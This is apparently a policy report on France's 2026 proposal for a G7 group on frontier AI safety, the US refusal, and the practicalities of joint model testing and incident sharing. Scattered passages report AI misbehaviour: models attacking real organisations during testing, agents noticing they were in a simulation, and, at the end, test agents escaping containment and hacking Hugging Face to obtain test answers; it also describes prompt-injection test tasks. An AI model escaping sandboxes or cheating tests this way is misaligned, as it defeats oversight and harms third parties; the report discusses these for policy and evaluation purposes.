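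Industry leaders criticised European regulation at the G20 innovation summit in North Carolina in early September. Elon Musk said that new things should be legal by default and that European rules slow progress, Axios reported. This is a serious argument about regulation, but the French group would not have regulated anyone. The argument applies only if one expects a group that shares information today to write binding rules later. That worry is common about international bodies, and the White House may well share it.

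Virkkunen thought the gap was smaller than the rhetoric suggested. She said the two sides often deal with the same safety concerns, although American safeguards tend to come from state laws and court cases. The voluntary framework supports her point, since by September both the United States and the EU wanted officials to look at some models before release. They disagreed about who should run the process and whether other countries should take part.

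### Reasons the White House did not give

Commentators gave several other explanations for American reluctance, most of them in June, before France proposed the group. These explanations are evidence of what Washington cared about, but nobody in the administration has publicly connected them to the refusal.

**Control over American models** is the most plausible of these. Euronews' *Western fears over Trump's AI ‘kill switch’ become reality at G7* (2026) reported that allies worried Washington could cut off their access to AI. Al Majalla described the June restrictions as the moment the US government began to treat advanced AI as a strategic capability. A government that holds this view would not want six others to know a model's weaknesses before it had decided who could use the model. Companies might also be less willing to volunteer a model if they expected the findings to reach foreign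 governments, some of which support competitors.

Yet the "trusted partners" talks at Évian suggest that the United States did not oppose all sharing. Washington may have preferred arrangements in which it decides, case by case, who gets what. That preference would count against the more ambitious version of the French group, but less so against a group that only passes on warnings.

**Competition with China** gives Washington a reason to keep details of American models within a small circle, but it could also be a reason to give allies more access. *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, in The Jerusalem Post, noted that broader access would help G7 countries build stronger cyber defences against rivals such as China. Brookings, in its analysis of the summer's AI summits, saw a widening divide between the United States and China, which would strengthen both reasons.

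Agathe Demarais of the European Council on Foreign Relations told Fortune (2026) that she expected little American interest in G7 pledges on a more inclusive approach to AI, because the United States and China lead the field and leave the other G7 economies little room to drive it. She was talking about pledges to help developing countries rather than safety testing, but her reasoning partly applies to testing too, since a country with most of the leading models has less to gain from pooling information with countries that have few.

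**Suspicion of European motives** may also have played a part. In June, ABC News covered the G7 meeting under the headline *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). At the November hearing, Le Hénanff argued for European preference and against dependence on American models. An American official could have seen the safety group as part of a campaign against American dominance, even if France wanted it for safety reasons.

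Finally, Washington may object more to coordination it does not lead than to international coordination itself. At the Évian lunch, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set AI rules, and Canada was receptive, according to Constantin's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026). The proposal led to nothing binding, and the administration doesn't appear to have taken it up since. Its stance at the G20 also suggests it does not want new bodies of any kind, so this explanation has the least evidence behind it.

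The general dislike of new international AI bodies explains the refusal best. It is the only explanation that an official stated before the October meeting and that also matches what the White House said afterwards. That dislike probably comes partly from the wish to keep control over American models.

### After the midterm elections

The midterm elections took place on 3 November, the day before Le Hénanff's hearing, so the White House reply reflects its position at about that time. As of 6 December, there was no public sign that the position had changed.

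The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, gave the United States an early opportunity to show a change in its position, but the United States did not sign. The call affirms a "shared interest and common responsibility" in building safe advanced AI. It is voluntary and creates no G7 body, so the two objections to the French group hardly apply to it.

Congress is more likely to act than the White House. Democrats won both houses, as WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) explains, but they do not take control until January 2027, after the French presidency has ended. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals before Congress in early December that would each create a frontier AI regulator in the Commerce Department. None is law, and each would need Trump's signature or a veto override. A new regulator would give the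 other six governments an obvious American office to work with, but it would not oblige the president to accept a G7 group.

The United States hosts the G20 leaders' summit in Miami in December, the next event on which Washington has a declared position. It would be awkward for American officials to ask the G20 not to create new AI bodies while agreeing to one in the G7 the same month.

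## The December talks and the end of the French presidency

Le Hénanff proposed that the talks reopen in December, the last month in which France can call G7 meetings and write the first drafts. The United States takes over both jobs on 1 January 2027. As of 6 December, no English or French source had reported that the talks had resumed or that any other member had agreed to resume them.

### What Le Hénanff proposed

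The public evidence for the proposal is one sentence in a Greek news report, in which Κουνέλη writes only that the minister proposed restarting the talks in December. Κουνέλη quotes the minister directly on the American refusal but paraphrases the proposal, so the minister's exact words are unclear.

The sentence gives no date for the meeting, no indication of whether ministers or officials would do the talking, and no reply from any other government. Le Hénanff may have put the idea to her G7 counterparts before the hearing, or she may only have been telling the senators what she wanted to happen next.

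The December talks were a proposal, and nothing public shows that they became an agreed meeting. France could schedule a video call by itself, but the talks would achieve little unless the Americans attended with permission to negotiate. In early November, the American position was that the others should wait.

A short summary above the Greek report is more definite. According to it, France plans to raise coordination again in its December talks, which sounds as if some talks were already scheduled. However, the site labels the summary as written by its own AI tool. It paraphrases the same article and adds no new evidence.

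The December date gave Washington about four weeks to finish its evaluation. Le Hénanff may have had some private indication of when it would finish. If not, she was hoping that an open-ended American review would fit the French schedule, even though Washington disliked the group and had no reason to hurry. She also told the senators that the Europeans were continuing on their own, so France was probably not counting on a breakthrough.

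### How much the lack of news means

Ministers' meetings tend to become public quickly. Japan's communications ministry published the results of the October videoconference a day later, according to 春夏冬. The French Foreign Ministry published the foreign ministers' November declaration just as quickly. Even the September talks, which produced no text, became public the same day because Canada's minister mentioned them. If the digital ministers had met again in November or early December, someone would probably have reported it by the 6th.

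G7 governments rarely announce calls between officials, so a French official could have sent Washington a shorter draft without anyone outside noticing. A revival might well begin this way, because after two meetings without an agreement, ministers have little reason to hold a third until their officials have something for them to approve.

The lack of reports has also been established only for English and French. A notice could exist in Japanese, German or Italian, and Japanese is the most important gap because the fullest account of the October meeting is in that language. December also still had 25 days left. The lack of reports is therefore not good evidence that France had dropped the plan.

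### The G7 and bilateral meetings after the hearing

French and Japanese officials discussed related matters in Tokyo on 5 November but announced no new agreement. Japan would have been a sensible place for France to start rebuilding support, because the Japanese minister had offered to help in October, although the member France needed to persuade was a different one.

News of a summit of G7 competition authorities appeared on 4 December, but the summit has no known link to the French proposal. These authorities deal with monopolies, mergers and cartels, and would not normally decide whether governments should test a model for dangerous abilities. They do have an interest in AI. In May the digital ministers welcomed G7 work on competition for computing power, data, energy and talent, according to Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities*, but that work is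 about who controls the market.

The foreign ministers' meeting in Paris on 9 and 10 November is much more relevant. France launched the Paris Call on the day the meeting began, but the Élysée published it separately and it is not a G7 text. France Diplomatie's *Joint declaration following the G7 Foreign Ministers Meeting in Paris* (2026) lists the United States in its opening line among the governments that issued it. The United States therefore approved a G7 text that dealt with frontier models six days after Le Hénanff announced the American refusal.

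### What the foreign ministers agreed

Frontier models were one of 17 subjects in the declaration, according to 日本時事新聞's *G7外相がパリで共同宣言 中国の対ロ支援を非難、台湾東方の活動に懸念 拉致の即時解決も要求* (2026), which translated and summarised the English text. The ministers recognised the scientific and economic opportunities but warned that hostile states and other malicious actors could use the models to carry out cyberattacks, commit crimes, or obtain or improve chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive capabilities. They agreed to continue discussing the subject through the Hiroshima AI Process and other channels.

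This goes a little further on misuse than the digital ministers' May declaration, which did not list nuclear or explosive capabilities. Otherwise, it covers less than France's October statement. The Japanese summary does not mention loss of control, testing before release, sharing information about AI incidents or a high-level group. The summary may be incomplete, but it would probably have mentioned a new G7 body for AI, especially since the Japanese outlet had covered the October option in detail.

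The rest of the declaration shows what Washington accepted on other subjects. On satellites and communications networks, the ministers encouraged governments to share information about accidents and work together on recovery exercises. The G7 launched a network of ports with Brazil and South Korea to combat drug smuggling. The ministers also praised the expansion of an alliance on critical minerals that began under the Canadian presidency in 2025.

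In November the United States accepted both a new G7 arrangement and the sharing of information about accidents, though not for AI. The White House's complaint about bureaucracy therefore looks more like a position on AI, or on this particular group, than a general rule. The ports network also gives France a model for a revised proposal, because it has a specific problem to deal with and a fairly obvious set of participants, which the high-level group lacked.

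American officials did not try to keep AI out of the meeting. A State Department account published afterwards listed five American priorities for the meeting, and the headline of Hessoun's *Ormuz, Ukraine, ONU, IA* (2026) puts AI alongside the Strait of Hormuz, Ukraine and the UN. That doesn't show what Washington wanted on AI. A State Department official gave a better indication in June, when he opposed global AI standards but saw some value in coordinating on "real-world harms" (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*, 2026). A passage about hostile actors who use AI for cyberattacks or weapons fits that position well.

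One American objection to global standards hardly applies to the G7. Nextgov reported that the White House did not want to give international organisations authority over rules that Russia and China could influence. Neither country is a G7 member, so if that were the main concern, a small group of allies should have been one of the easier formats for Washington to accept. Its refusal in October suggests that other concerns mattered more.

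### Tests for revived, narrowed and dropped

So little information is public that people can easily read too much into a single call or statement. The tests below rely on what anyone outside the governments could observe.

| Outcome | What would show it | Position on 6 December |
|---|---|---|
| Revived | All members, including the United States, accept a mandate for a high-level group | Not met |
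| Narrowed | Members agree on a smaller task, a smaller membership or an existing channel for part of the work | Partly met, by the foreign ministers' declaration |
| Dropped | The French presidency ends with no agreed text and no handover of the work | Cannot be met before 31 December |

The clearest evidence that the group had been revived would be a joint text that names it and gives it at least one task. The mandate could be short and wouldn't need to include joint testing, as long as the members were creating the group itself. An announcement by the United States that it was joining would also be enough, even if the members kept the mandate private. A meeting in December would not be enough, because France has already held two that led to nothing. Nor would another chair's statement, since France can write one without American approval.

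**Narrowed.** This is the hardest outcome to judge, because some version of it is nearly always possible. The foreign ministers chose an existing channel, the Hiroshima process, which counts on a loose reading, but they agreed only to continue a discussion. Digital Watch noted that the digital ministers welcomed a revised version of the process's reporting framework in May. Neither the process nor the revision resulted from Le Hénanff's proposal.

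A stricter test is whether anyone takes on work that France wanted the new group to do and that no one was doing before. For example, the members could:

- name one official in each capital to receive urgent warnings about a model;
- add biological misuse or loss of control to the work of an existing G7 group;
- open the finance track's planned AI exercises to digital ministries and testing bodies;
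- agree on a common form for reporting serious incidents to each other.

As of 6 December there was no public evidence of any of these, so the proposal had not been narrowed on the stricter test either. But the foreign ministers' declaration makes this outcome more likely, because it gives all seven governments an agreed sentence to build on.

France could also use the talks on risk assessment that the G7 digital ministers promised in May, which the United States has already accepted. But if France only continued those talks under a new name, it would have no more than it had in May, before it asked for the group.

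The six other governments could create a group without Washington, or the Europeans could create one among themselves. Le Hénanff's remark points towards the European version. Either group would count as a narrower form of the proposal but not as a G7 decision, and it would start without the government that has the most direct access to American developers.

Nobody can apply the test for whether the plan has been dropped until January, and it would be sensible to wait a few weeks longer, because officials might have passed on a draft privately and the new chair might mention the subject in its programme. A firm statement from the United States that it would not discuss the group in 2027 would settle the matter sooner. If Le Hénanff stopped mentioning it in public, that would be only weak evidence.

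If France issues a second chair's statement in late December that again lists the group as an option, it will have produced a text, but no other member will have accepted anything. It would be more accurate to call the proposal dropped, unless the United States also agreed to keep the option on the agenda.

### Could the G7 still agree before 31 December?

The timing alone does not rule out a December agreement. In 2025, the G7 industry, digital and technology ministers issued their joint declaration in Montréal on 9 December, 22 days before the Canadian presidency ended. The last check for news was on 6 December 2026, so this report would not cover an agreement reached on 9 December that year.

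The comparison is less encouraging on substance. In Montréal the ministers presented their initiatives as ways to increase prosperity and economic security, which are easier subjects than the weaknesses of another country's most valuable AI models. France also had less need for a December text, since its digital track had already produced a joint declaration in May. And while Canada was handing over to a government that wanted to continue some of its technology work, such as the quantum group, France is handing over to the government that turned down its proposal.

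The May negotiations are probably a better guide to how a late agreement might be reached. Two days before the digital ministers met, French officials told reporters that the United States would not commit to tackling the environmental impact of technology in the joint text. It was also unwilling to discuss regulating "industry players", according to *US refuses to budge on environmental impact of tech, regulating Big Tech* (Herrero, 2026). The officials said consensus was hardest to find on the environment. All the members still approved a declaration on 29 May, which included a passage on energy. France had preferred to weaken the text rather than lose US support.

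In October France chose to publish its own fuller account on AI security, and in December it would face the same choice. If it wants American agreement by the end of the year, it will probably have to give up joint assessment of models and perhaps the name "high-level group" as well. In return it might get a paragraph about sharing warnings of serious misuse, which officials could agree on by email and a short videoconference. If it insists on the larger group, it will most likely end the year with another chair's statement, or nothing.

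France could also use a different track. The foreign ministers agreed on a passage about frontier models three weeks after the digital ministers had failed to. The State Department normally leads for the United States in the foreign ministers' track, and the Treasury leads in the finance track. However, a White House official rejected the French group, so a friendlier department might not have the authority to accept it.

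A full revival by 31 December looks unlikely. The Americans would have to finish their evaluation, change their position and approve a mandate in less than four weeks, while also hosting the G20 leaders that month. A small agreement on information sharing is more plausible, but I would not call it probable without some sign that Washington has begun to negotiate.

### What passes to the United States

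The G7 presidency follows a fixed order in which the United States comes after France, as it did in 2020. In June, replying to a parliamentary question from Rauch (2026), the French government told the National Assembly that its presidency ran until December and that it intended to keep moving G7 decisions forward until then.

Washington's plans for its 2027 presidency are unclear. The five priorities in Hessoun were for the November meeting, not for 2027. They make it likely that AI will be on the American agenda, but the focus could be exports of American technology or defence against hostile states, with no shared safety work.

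A new chair can't cancel a joint declaration it inherits, but it can stop scheduling the meetings at which members would carry it out. It can also continue the work, as France did with the minerals alliance, a Canadian project that the members then enlarged.

Different parts of the AI work would therefore face different risks in January:

- **The high-level group** has no mandate, so there is nothing for the new chair to continue. The other members would have to propose it again, to a chair that has already refused it.
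- **The May talks on risk assessment** have American approval, but they began as a task for the French presidency. They could fade if the new chair did not call further meetings.
- **The Hiroshima reporting framework** is safer, because the OECD runs it and companies can go on submitting reports whoever chairs the G7.
- **The foreign ministers' promise to continue discussions** also has American approval. It is vague, but the other six can quote it when they ask for AI safety to be on the 2027 agenda.

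France could improve its chances by leaving behind a short, specific document, such as a one-page draft mandate or a list of contact officials. The other governments could then raise it in 2027 without starting again. Some will also have other options. Britain, for example, wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026).

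The idea could survive an American presidency of the G7. In 2018 France and Canada proposed an international panel on AI, and the first Trump administration was the only G7 government to oppose it. The administration joined in May 2020, while the United States was chairing the G7. The body started the following month as the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, and American officials presented their membership partly as a way to counter China.

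This is a surprisingly close parallel, since the same two countries were behind the idea and the same US president was in office. But the partnership mostly produced research and advice, and joining it did not require the United States to disclose the weaknesses of an unreleased American model. The United States would most easily accept a 2027 version of the French group if membership required equally little, or if it could present the group as an American initiative.

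## Joint testing of frontier models

Le Hénanff wanted the G7 group to assess frontier models, which is much harder than passing on warnings. Even with excellent tests, the other six governments could have no models to run them on, because Washington can block foreign access to American models, as it did in June with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In September it asked companies to withhold new models from British testers until American testers had finished, though it had reportedly dropped the request by mid-October.

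### What a G7 group would need

A government can get access to an unreleased model through a legal right or with the developer's consent. In late 2026 it nearly always needed consent. Leading developers voluntarily let the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) test models before release, as Stan explained in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). A developer can end this access whenever it likes, or when another government pressures it. A legal right is more secure, but hard to enforce against a company that keeps the model on American servers and hasn't put it on sale in the country that wants to test it.

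Testing a model through ordinary customer access, with its safeguards on, shows roughly what other customers could do with it. To find out what the model could do for an attacker who had got past the safeguards, testers also need a version with them switched off. For a closed model, only the developer can supply that version.

Secure facilities have to prevent theft and contain the model during tests, and containment is difficult. Muncaster reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026) that models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked "real people and organizations" during AISI tests. Bloomberg has called AISI the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, so smaller institutes would probably find containment harder. A developer can avoid sending a copy abroad by hosting the model itself and giving testers remote access. But the developer may then be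 able to see the test questions, which it could use to train a model to do well on them.

The governments wouldn't all have to run the same tests, but they would have to agree on what counts as a bad result. They would also have to agree quickly, because tests become too easy as models improve. The AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range is a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its builders planted no weaknesses in it, so a model has to find a way in that nobody intended. The institute tried three OpenAI models on the range, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December. Two beat it, as Kovacs reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (2026). If seven governments took a year to agree on such a test, it could be too easy by the time they used it.

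Testing also takes a lot of people. The report on the International Network's third joint exercise lists about 70 contributors, even though most of that exercise used fairly simple public tasks. A G7 group would need specialists in computer attacks and biological weapons, many of them with security clearance, who were available when a model arrived. INESIA, the French testing body, has published advice for institutes short of time, computing power or experts. It recommends that they first work out which decision the results will inform, then start with light tests and go deeper only where those show something.

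If too many officials see confidential test results, companies will stop volunteering their models, and instructions for bypassing a safeguard may reach people who want to use them. But restricting the results too tightly may keep a warning from the people who need it. The Canadian AI Safety Institute has argued that evaluators should share as much as possible about their aims and methods and hold back only sensitive details, such as test questions on biological weapons or new ways around safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises both the Canadian and the French advice. The Canadian rule makes sense for published research, but a G7 group would spend much of its time on the details that rule would hold back, so it would still have to decide who could read them.

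A bad test result is useful only if someone acts on it, and the record so far is poor. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, Stephen Casper and colleagues reviewed 449 evaluation reports and identified 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these findings (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly linked to the finding. Policymakers did somewhat better, but they took binding action in only one case. Companies may have fixed other problems without announcing it, so the real record is probably better than these figures. Still, without the power to delay a release, a G7 group would have had to persuade either the company or the US government to act.

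### The national testing bodies

Five G7 countries have their own testing body in the International Network. Germany and Italy take part only through the European Commission, whose AI Office does the EU's testing work. Canada's institute and the American centre are both abbreviated CAISI, but here CAISI means the American one.

| Body | Can it force a developer to hand over a model? | Access to unreleased American models, late 2026 |
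|---|---|---|
| CAISI (United States) | No, though the US government can restrict exports | Through the voluntary framework |
| AI Security Institute (United Kingdom) | No | By agreement with developers, with an interruption in September |
| AI Office (EU) | Yes, for models on the EU market | No public sign of regular access |
| INESIA (France) | No | No public sign of regular access |
| AI Safety Institute (Japan) | No | No public sign of regular access |
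| Canadian AI Safety Institute | No | No public sign of regular access |

The EU has the strongest powers on paper. Under its AI Act, the AI Office can demand documents from a company, ask for access to its general-purpose model and evaluate it. The European Commission can fine the company or require it to restrict or withdraw the model. The Act's original timetable allowed fines from August 2026. But these powers are designed for models on the European market, and they give the AI Office much less power over a model that a company is still testing in California or sells only to Americans.

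Before the June order, Anthropic had let selected organisations in more than 15 countries use its Mythos model to scan their own computer systems for flaws. The organisations included power, water and healthcare organisations, The Jerusalem Post reported. But in mid-June the EU was still seeking access so that it could study what the model meant for security.

AISI, a research organisation inside a British ministry, has no power to demand anything, yet it has had far better access than the AI Office. It tested the OpenAI models on Zero Energy with their cyber safeguards disabled, which it could hardly have done without the company's help. Its published summary doesn't indicate whether the tests took place before release.

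CAISI can't compel a company either, but it belongs to the US Commerce Department, which issued the June order. Only the American testers have both early access and a government that recently cut off foreign access to a frontier model. This is the biggest imbalance among the members of a G7 group. If the other six found a serious problem, they would still need the US government or the developer to act on it before release.

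INESIA brings together existing French state bodies rather than adding a new regulator. Like the Japanese and Canadian institutes, it has mostly worked on methods that others can use. All three have useful experience of joint exercises, but this has not given them the relationships with developers that AISI has built since 2023.

### What the International Network has tested

The International Network has ten members: the five G7 institutes, the European Commission, and bodies from Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. It has run three joint testing exercises that are public. American, British and Singaporean experts led the first, in November 2024, on an open-weight model from Meta, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. In the second, in February 2025, the members checked how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department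 of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise.

The third exercise is the best guide to what joint testing involves. The Network published the first results when its members met in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The Commission and eight countries took part, including France, Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom. The United States did not, although the testers used software that CAISI had written.

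The testing covered agents, meaning models that plan a task and carry it out with tools such as email or a web browser. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give the full account in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, but don't name any of the models.

#### Fraud and leaks of personal data

Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Its institute gave 156 tasks to two models, a large closed one (Model A) and a smaller open-weight one (Model B). It tested them in nine languages: English, French, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin Chinese, Hindi, Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili. The agents used simulated tools, so they could not steal real money even if they agreed to.

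Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed if it refused. In others the user asked for something harmless, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. Other requests were innocent but could easily go wrong, such as a request to post a batch of tweets, one of which contained a password.

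Model A passed about 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and averaged 46%. Model B averaged 23%. The best results in the previous exercise, which used ordinary conversation, were about 99%. Results were slightly better in English overall, but not for both models or in every type of task.

These numbers mix safety with competence, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or couldn't use the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out roughly 30% of the harmless tasks. It would therefore be a mistake for a government to read "46%" as the share of cases in which Model A was safe, or the other 54% as the share in which it was willing to commit a crime.

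The testers also examined whether other models could do the marking. People checked every result in each language, and the testers compared their verdicts with those of two judge models. The better judge's verdicts differed from the human ones in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other's in 23% to 41%. Both were usually too lenient. One judge's output stated that an agent had begun a malicious task but still marked the agent's response as an outright refusal.

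Human marking is slow, so a G7 group that can't trust automatic judges needs enough people and time to read what the agents did.

#### Cyberattacks

The United Kingdom led the cybersecurity work. British, Australian and EU testers ran two open-weight models, E and F, on two public sets of hacking puzzles. One set, Cybench, has 40 professional-level puzzles, and the other, Intercode, has 79 that proved much easier. The testers gave each model ten attempts at every puzzle and then changed one setting at a time to see its effect.

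The choice of puzzle set mattered more than anything else the testers varied. If France tested a model on Cybench and Japan tested it on Intercode, they could reach quite different views of how dangerous it was without either making an error. The number of attempts also mattered, because each model solved about half of the Intercode puzzles in some attempts but not in others. A single attempt could easily have missed an ability that the model had.

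When the testers doubled Model E's computing allowance, it solved almost no additional Cybench tasks, even though it had used up the original allowance on about 81% of the tasks it failed. It had been using that computing effort unproductively. The official summary, the AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*, warns that stronger models might make better use of a larger allowance.

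#### Why the results were hard to compare

Some of the difficulties came from the small scale of the exercise. A two-point difference in a pass rate amounted to about three tasks, and Singapore's team ran each combination of model and language only once. Other problems would have remained in a much bigger exercise:

- Translators had to decide how much of the tools' computer code to translate, and a name that they changed in the task but not in the tool could make the tool fail.
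- People disagreed about what was harmful. Some tasks asked an agent to send personal data to a doctor, and annotators could reasonably differ on whether that was safe.
- Some agents realised that they were in a simulation. In English, the testers noticed this at least twice with Model A and five times with Model B.
- Faults in the test computers affected between 13% and 40% of the hacking tasks that the models failed, so the scores may be too low.

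According to Seah and colleagues, Model E did worse when the testers made its answers more random, while Model F was barely affected. The official summary has the two models the other way round. The exercise was low-stakes, with anonymous models and months to check the text. A G7 group that had to warn a finance ministry within days would be at least as likely to make this kind of mistake, and the mistake would matter much more.

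The Network has since worked more on methods than on new joint tests. CAISI hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025. NIST (2026), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, wrote afterwards that the centre would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guide to good practice, which covers how to choose tests and make results comparable. France was right to want to build on this work, but the members compared methods on a few models, and nothing public suggests that any was an unreleased frontier model. The Network has no standing arrangement for receiving such models.

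### Why access depends on Washington

#### The June order

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic turned both models off for all customers to make sure it complied. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

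The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026). Anthropic complained that it had received no detailed written explanation of the safeguard problem that prompted the order. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Anthropic later announced that the government had lifted the controls, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5*. Access returned on 1 July.

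The word "national" in the order mattered for joint testing because it extended the restrictions to foreigners inside the United States. British or Japanese officials therefore couldn't test the models even in Washington unless the US government made an exception, however secure their institute or friendly their government. A ban only on sending the models abroad would have allowed such visits.

#### Trusted partners

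Allies looked for such an exception at Évian a few days later. At the summit's opening dinner on 15 June, several delegations talked with American officials, mainly Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, about wider access. Two days later Macron led a discussion with the other leaders and technology executives about using "trusted partners" to deploy the most advanced models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). He had also discussed options with Anthropic's chief executive.

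The idea never seems to have become a G7 scheme. No list of partners or criteria for joining appeared, and the matter became less urgent once Washington lifted the June controls. In any case, the plan was mainly about using the models, for example to find flaws in a country's own software. A trusted partner would not necessarily have had the right to test an unreleased version or to publish what it found.

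A looser form of the idea survived, with the US government in charge. In July two people told CNBC that the administration had begun dictating which companies and organisations could use new frontier models, a choice developers had previously made themselves. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a copy of the CNBC report, adds that a White House official denied that it approves releases. In September Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations and wrote that it was working with the US government to add "domestic and international partners". Foreign organisations might still get access, but only case by case.

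#### The September request

Anthropic left AISI out of its pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1, the first time it had excluded the institute, according to Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026). Later that month, it emerged that the White House had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates US cybersecurity policy.

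A senior official told Politico that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners saw the models. The official also gave the reason "Because they're American companies" and claimed that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That claim is hard to reconcile with AISI's record of testing models before release, unless earlier American reviews left the British time to test the models too.

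The French headline *Washington refuse qu'Anthropic et OpenAI soumettent leurs derniers modèles d'IA* (2026) overstates the request as a refusal to allow independent evaluation, but the article under it describes a rule about who tests first. That distinction didn't help AISI much at the time. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports suggested that AISI would not get to test them. If the American review lasts until release day, testing second leaves AISI no time to test before release.

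On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request and that developers could give AISI early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, described this as a softer American stance on international AI safety work. Neither the White House nor the companies had confirmed the reversal to Reuters at that point. If the report is right, Washington accepted British testing nine days before the October meeting at which the G7 failed to agree on a group. The Americans were apparently willing to let one trusted institute test models under private agreements with the developers, but not to promise the same access to six governments.

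### A hypothetical 30-day test

In this invented example, an American company gives the US government a new model on day 1 and plans to release it on day 31. CAISI takes 15 days to test it. The other six G7 governments each want a week, which is short for anything beyond light testing. The company and the US government agree to let them try.

| Arrangement | When the six governments test | How many finish before release |
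|---|---|---|
| In turn, after CAISI | Days 16 to 57 | Two |
| Together, after CAISI | Days 16 to 22 | Six |
| Together, alongside CAISI | Days 1 to 7 | Six |

Testing in turn doesn't work, because six separate weeks would take 42 days even if CAISI gave up its own turn. Testing together works in theory and leaves eight days after the foreign tests to compare results and fix problems, but CAISI has to finish by day 23. If it needs the whole 30 days, the others get no time to test, as happens under a rule that puts American testers first and sets no deadline for them.

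Testing alongside CAISI would give everyone the most time, but the September request ruled it out. It would also require six teams to be ready on the same morning, and only the British team has much practice.

The governments could save effort by dividing the tests by subject. Britain might take cyberattacks, France and Canada biological misuse, and Japan loss of control, while Germany and Italy checked the results. Or they could all send staff to a single secure site in London. Either plan would leave fewer places where the model or the results could leak. But each government would have to trust tests it had not run, so they would need to agree on the pass marks before testing starts.

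Suppose that on day 20 the British team finds a way to make the model write working attack software, and the company adds a new safeguard on day 24. The other teams have then tested a version that nobody will release, and six days remain to test the new one. If the safeguard is weak, the six can ask the company to wait, but it can decline. If Washington reacts to the British finding with an order like the one in June, all the foreign testers lose access to the model at once, including the team that found the problem.

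Under the real framework, which is voluntary, the company could also offer much less time.

### Testing without American consent

The other six can't test an unreleased American model if Washington is determined to stop them, but they can test quite a lot else.

The other six G7 governments can test American models after release, as paying customers. This is too late to prevent a bad release, but it could still be useful. The US government learned of the Fable 5 weakness within days of the launch, and a second set of testers might find the next one sooner. The six governments could share the work and report what they find to the developer. However, they would mostly see the model with its safeguards on, and the developer could object to aggressive tests or close their accounts. The June order also showed that the US government can take away a released model.

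**Open-weight models** suit joint testing much better than closed ones. Once the weights are public, each government can run an identical copy on its own machines, remove the safeguards and repeat the others' tests. The developer cannot see the questions or withdraw the model. This is why open-weight models worked well for the Network's cybersecurity tests. The best ones usually trail the best closed models, so governments would learn less about the newest dangers than about what criminals could already run themselves. Since nobody can recall a downloaded model, the results might be more useful to the people defending banks and hospitals than to the developer.

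**Models from the other members' companies** could be used to practise pre-release testing. ABC News reported that the heads of several such companies were at Évian, including those of Mistral (France), Cohere (Canada), Black Forest Labs (Germany) and Sakana AI (Japan). France could ask Mistral to give the other five governments and the AI Office a few weeks with its next model before release. Mistral would probably want a promise of confidentiality, and the governments would have to write rules on results, which they would need for an American model anyway. Mistral's models may not worry officials most, but a trial with one would show whether six governments can receive a model, test it and agree on a verdict within a month.

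Britain could also share more of what it learns from American models. It would need the developers' permission to pass on confidential results, and it might hesitate to ask, since they grant it access voluntarily and Washington interrupted that access as recently as September. Sharing its tests would be safer. If AISI gave the other five governments a copy of a range like Zero Energy, they could use it on any model they could get.

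## Sharing information about AI incidents

This part of the French plan required much less of Washington, because a government can warn its allies about a dangerous AI incident without letting them test the model. It also addressed a gap, since European and Californian law require some developers to report serious incidents to an authority, but neither requires that authority to warn Japan or Canada.

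### How a warning would travel

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an isolated test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks, and had switched off the filters that normally block such work. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then hacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes this as the first known autonomous cyber incident involving systems not yet available to the public.

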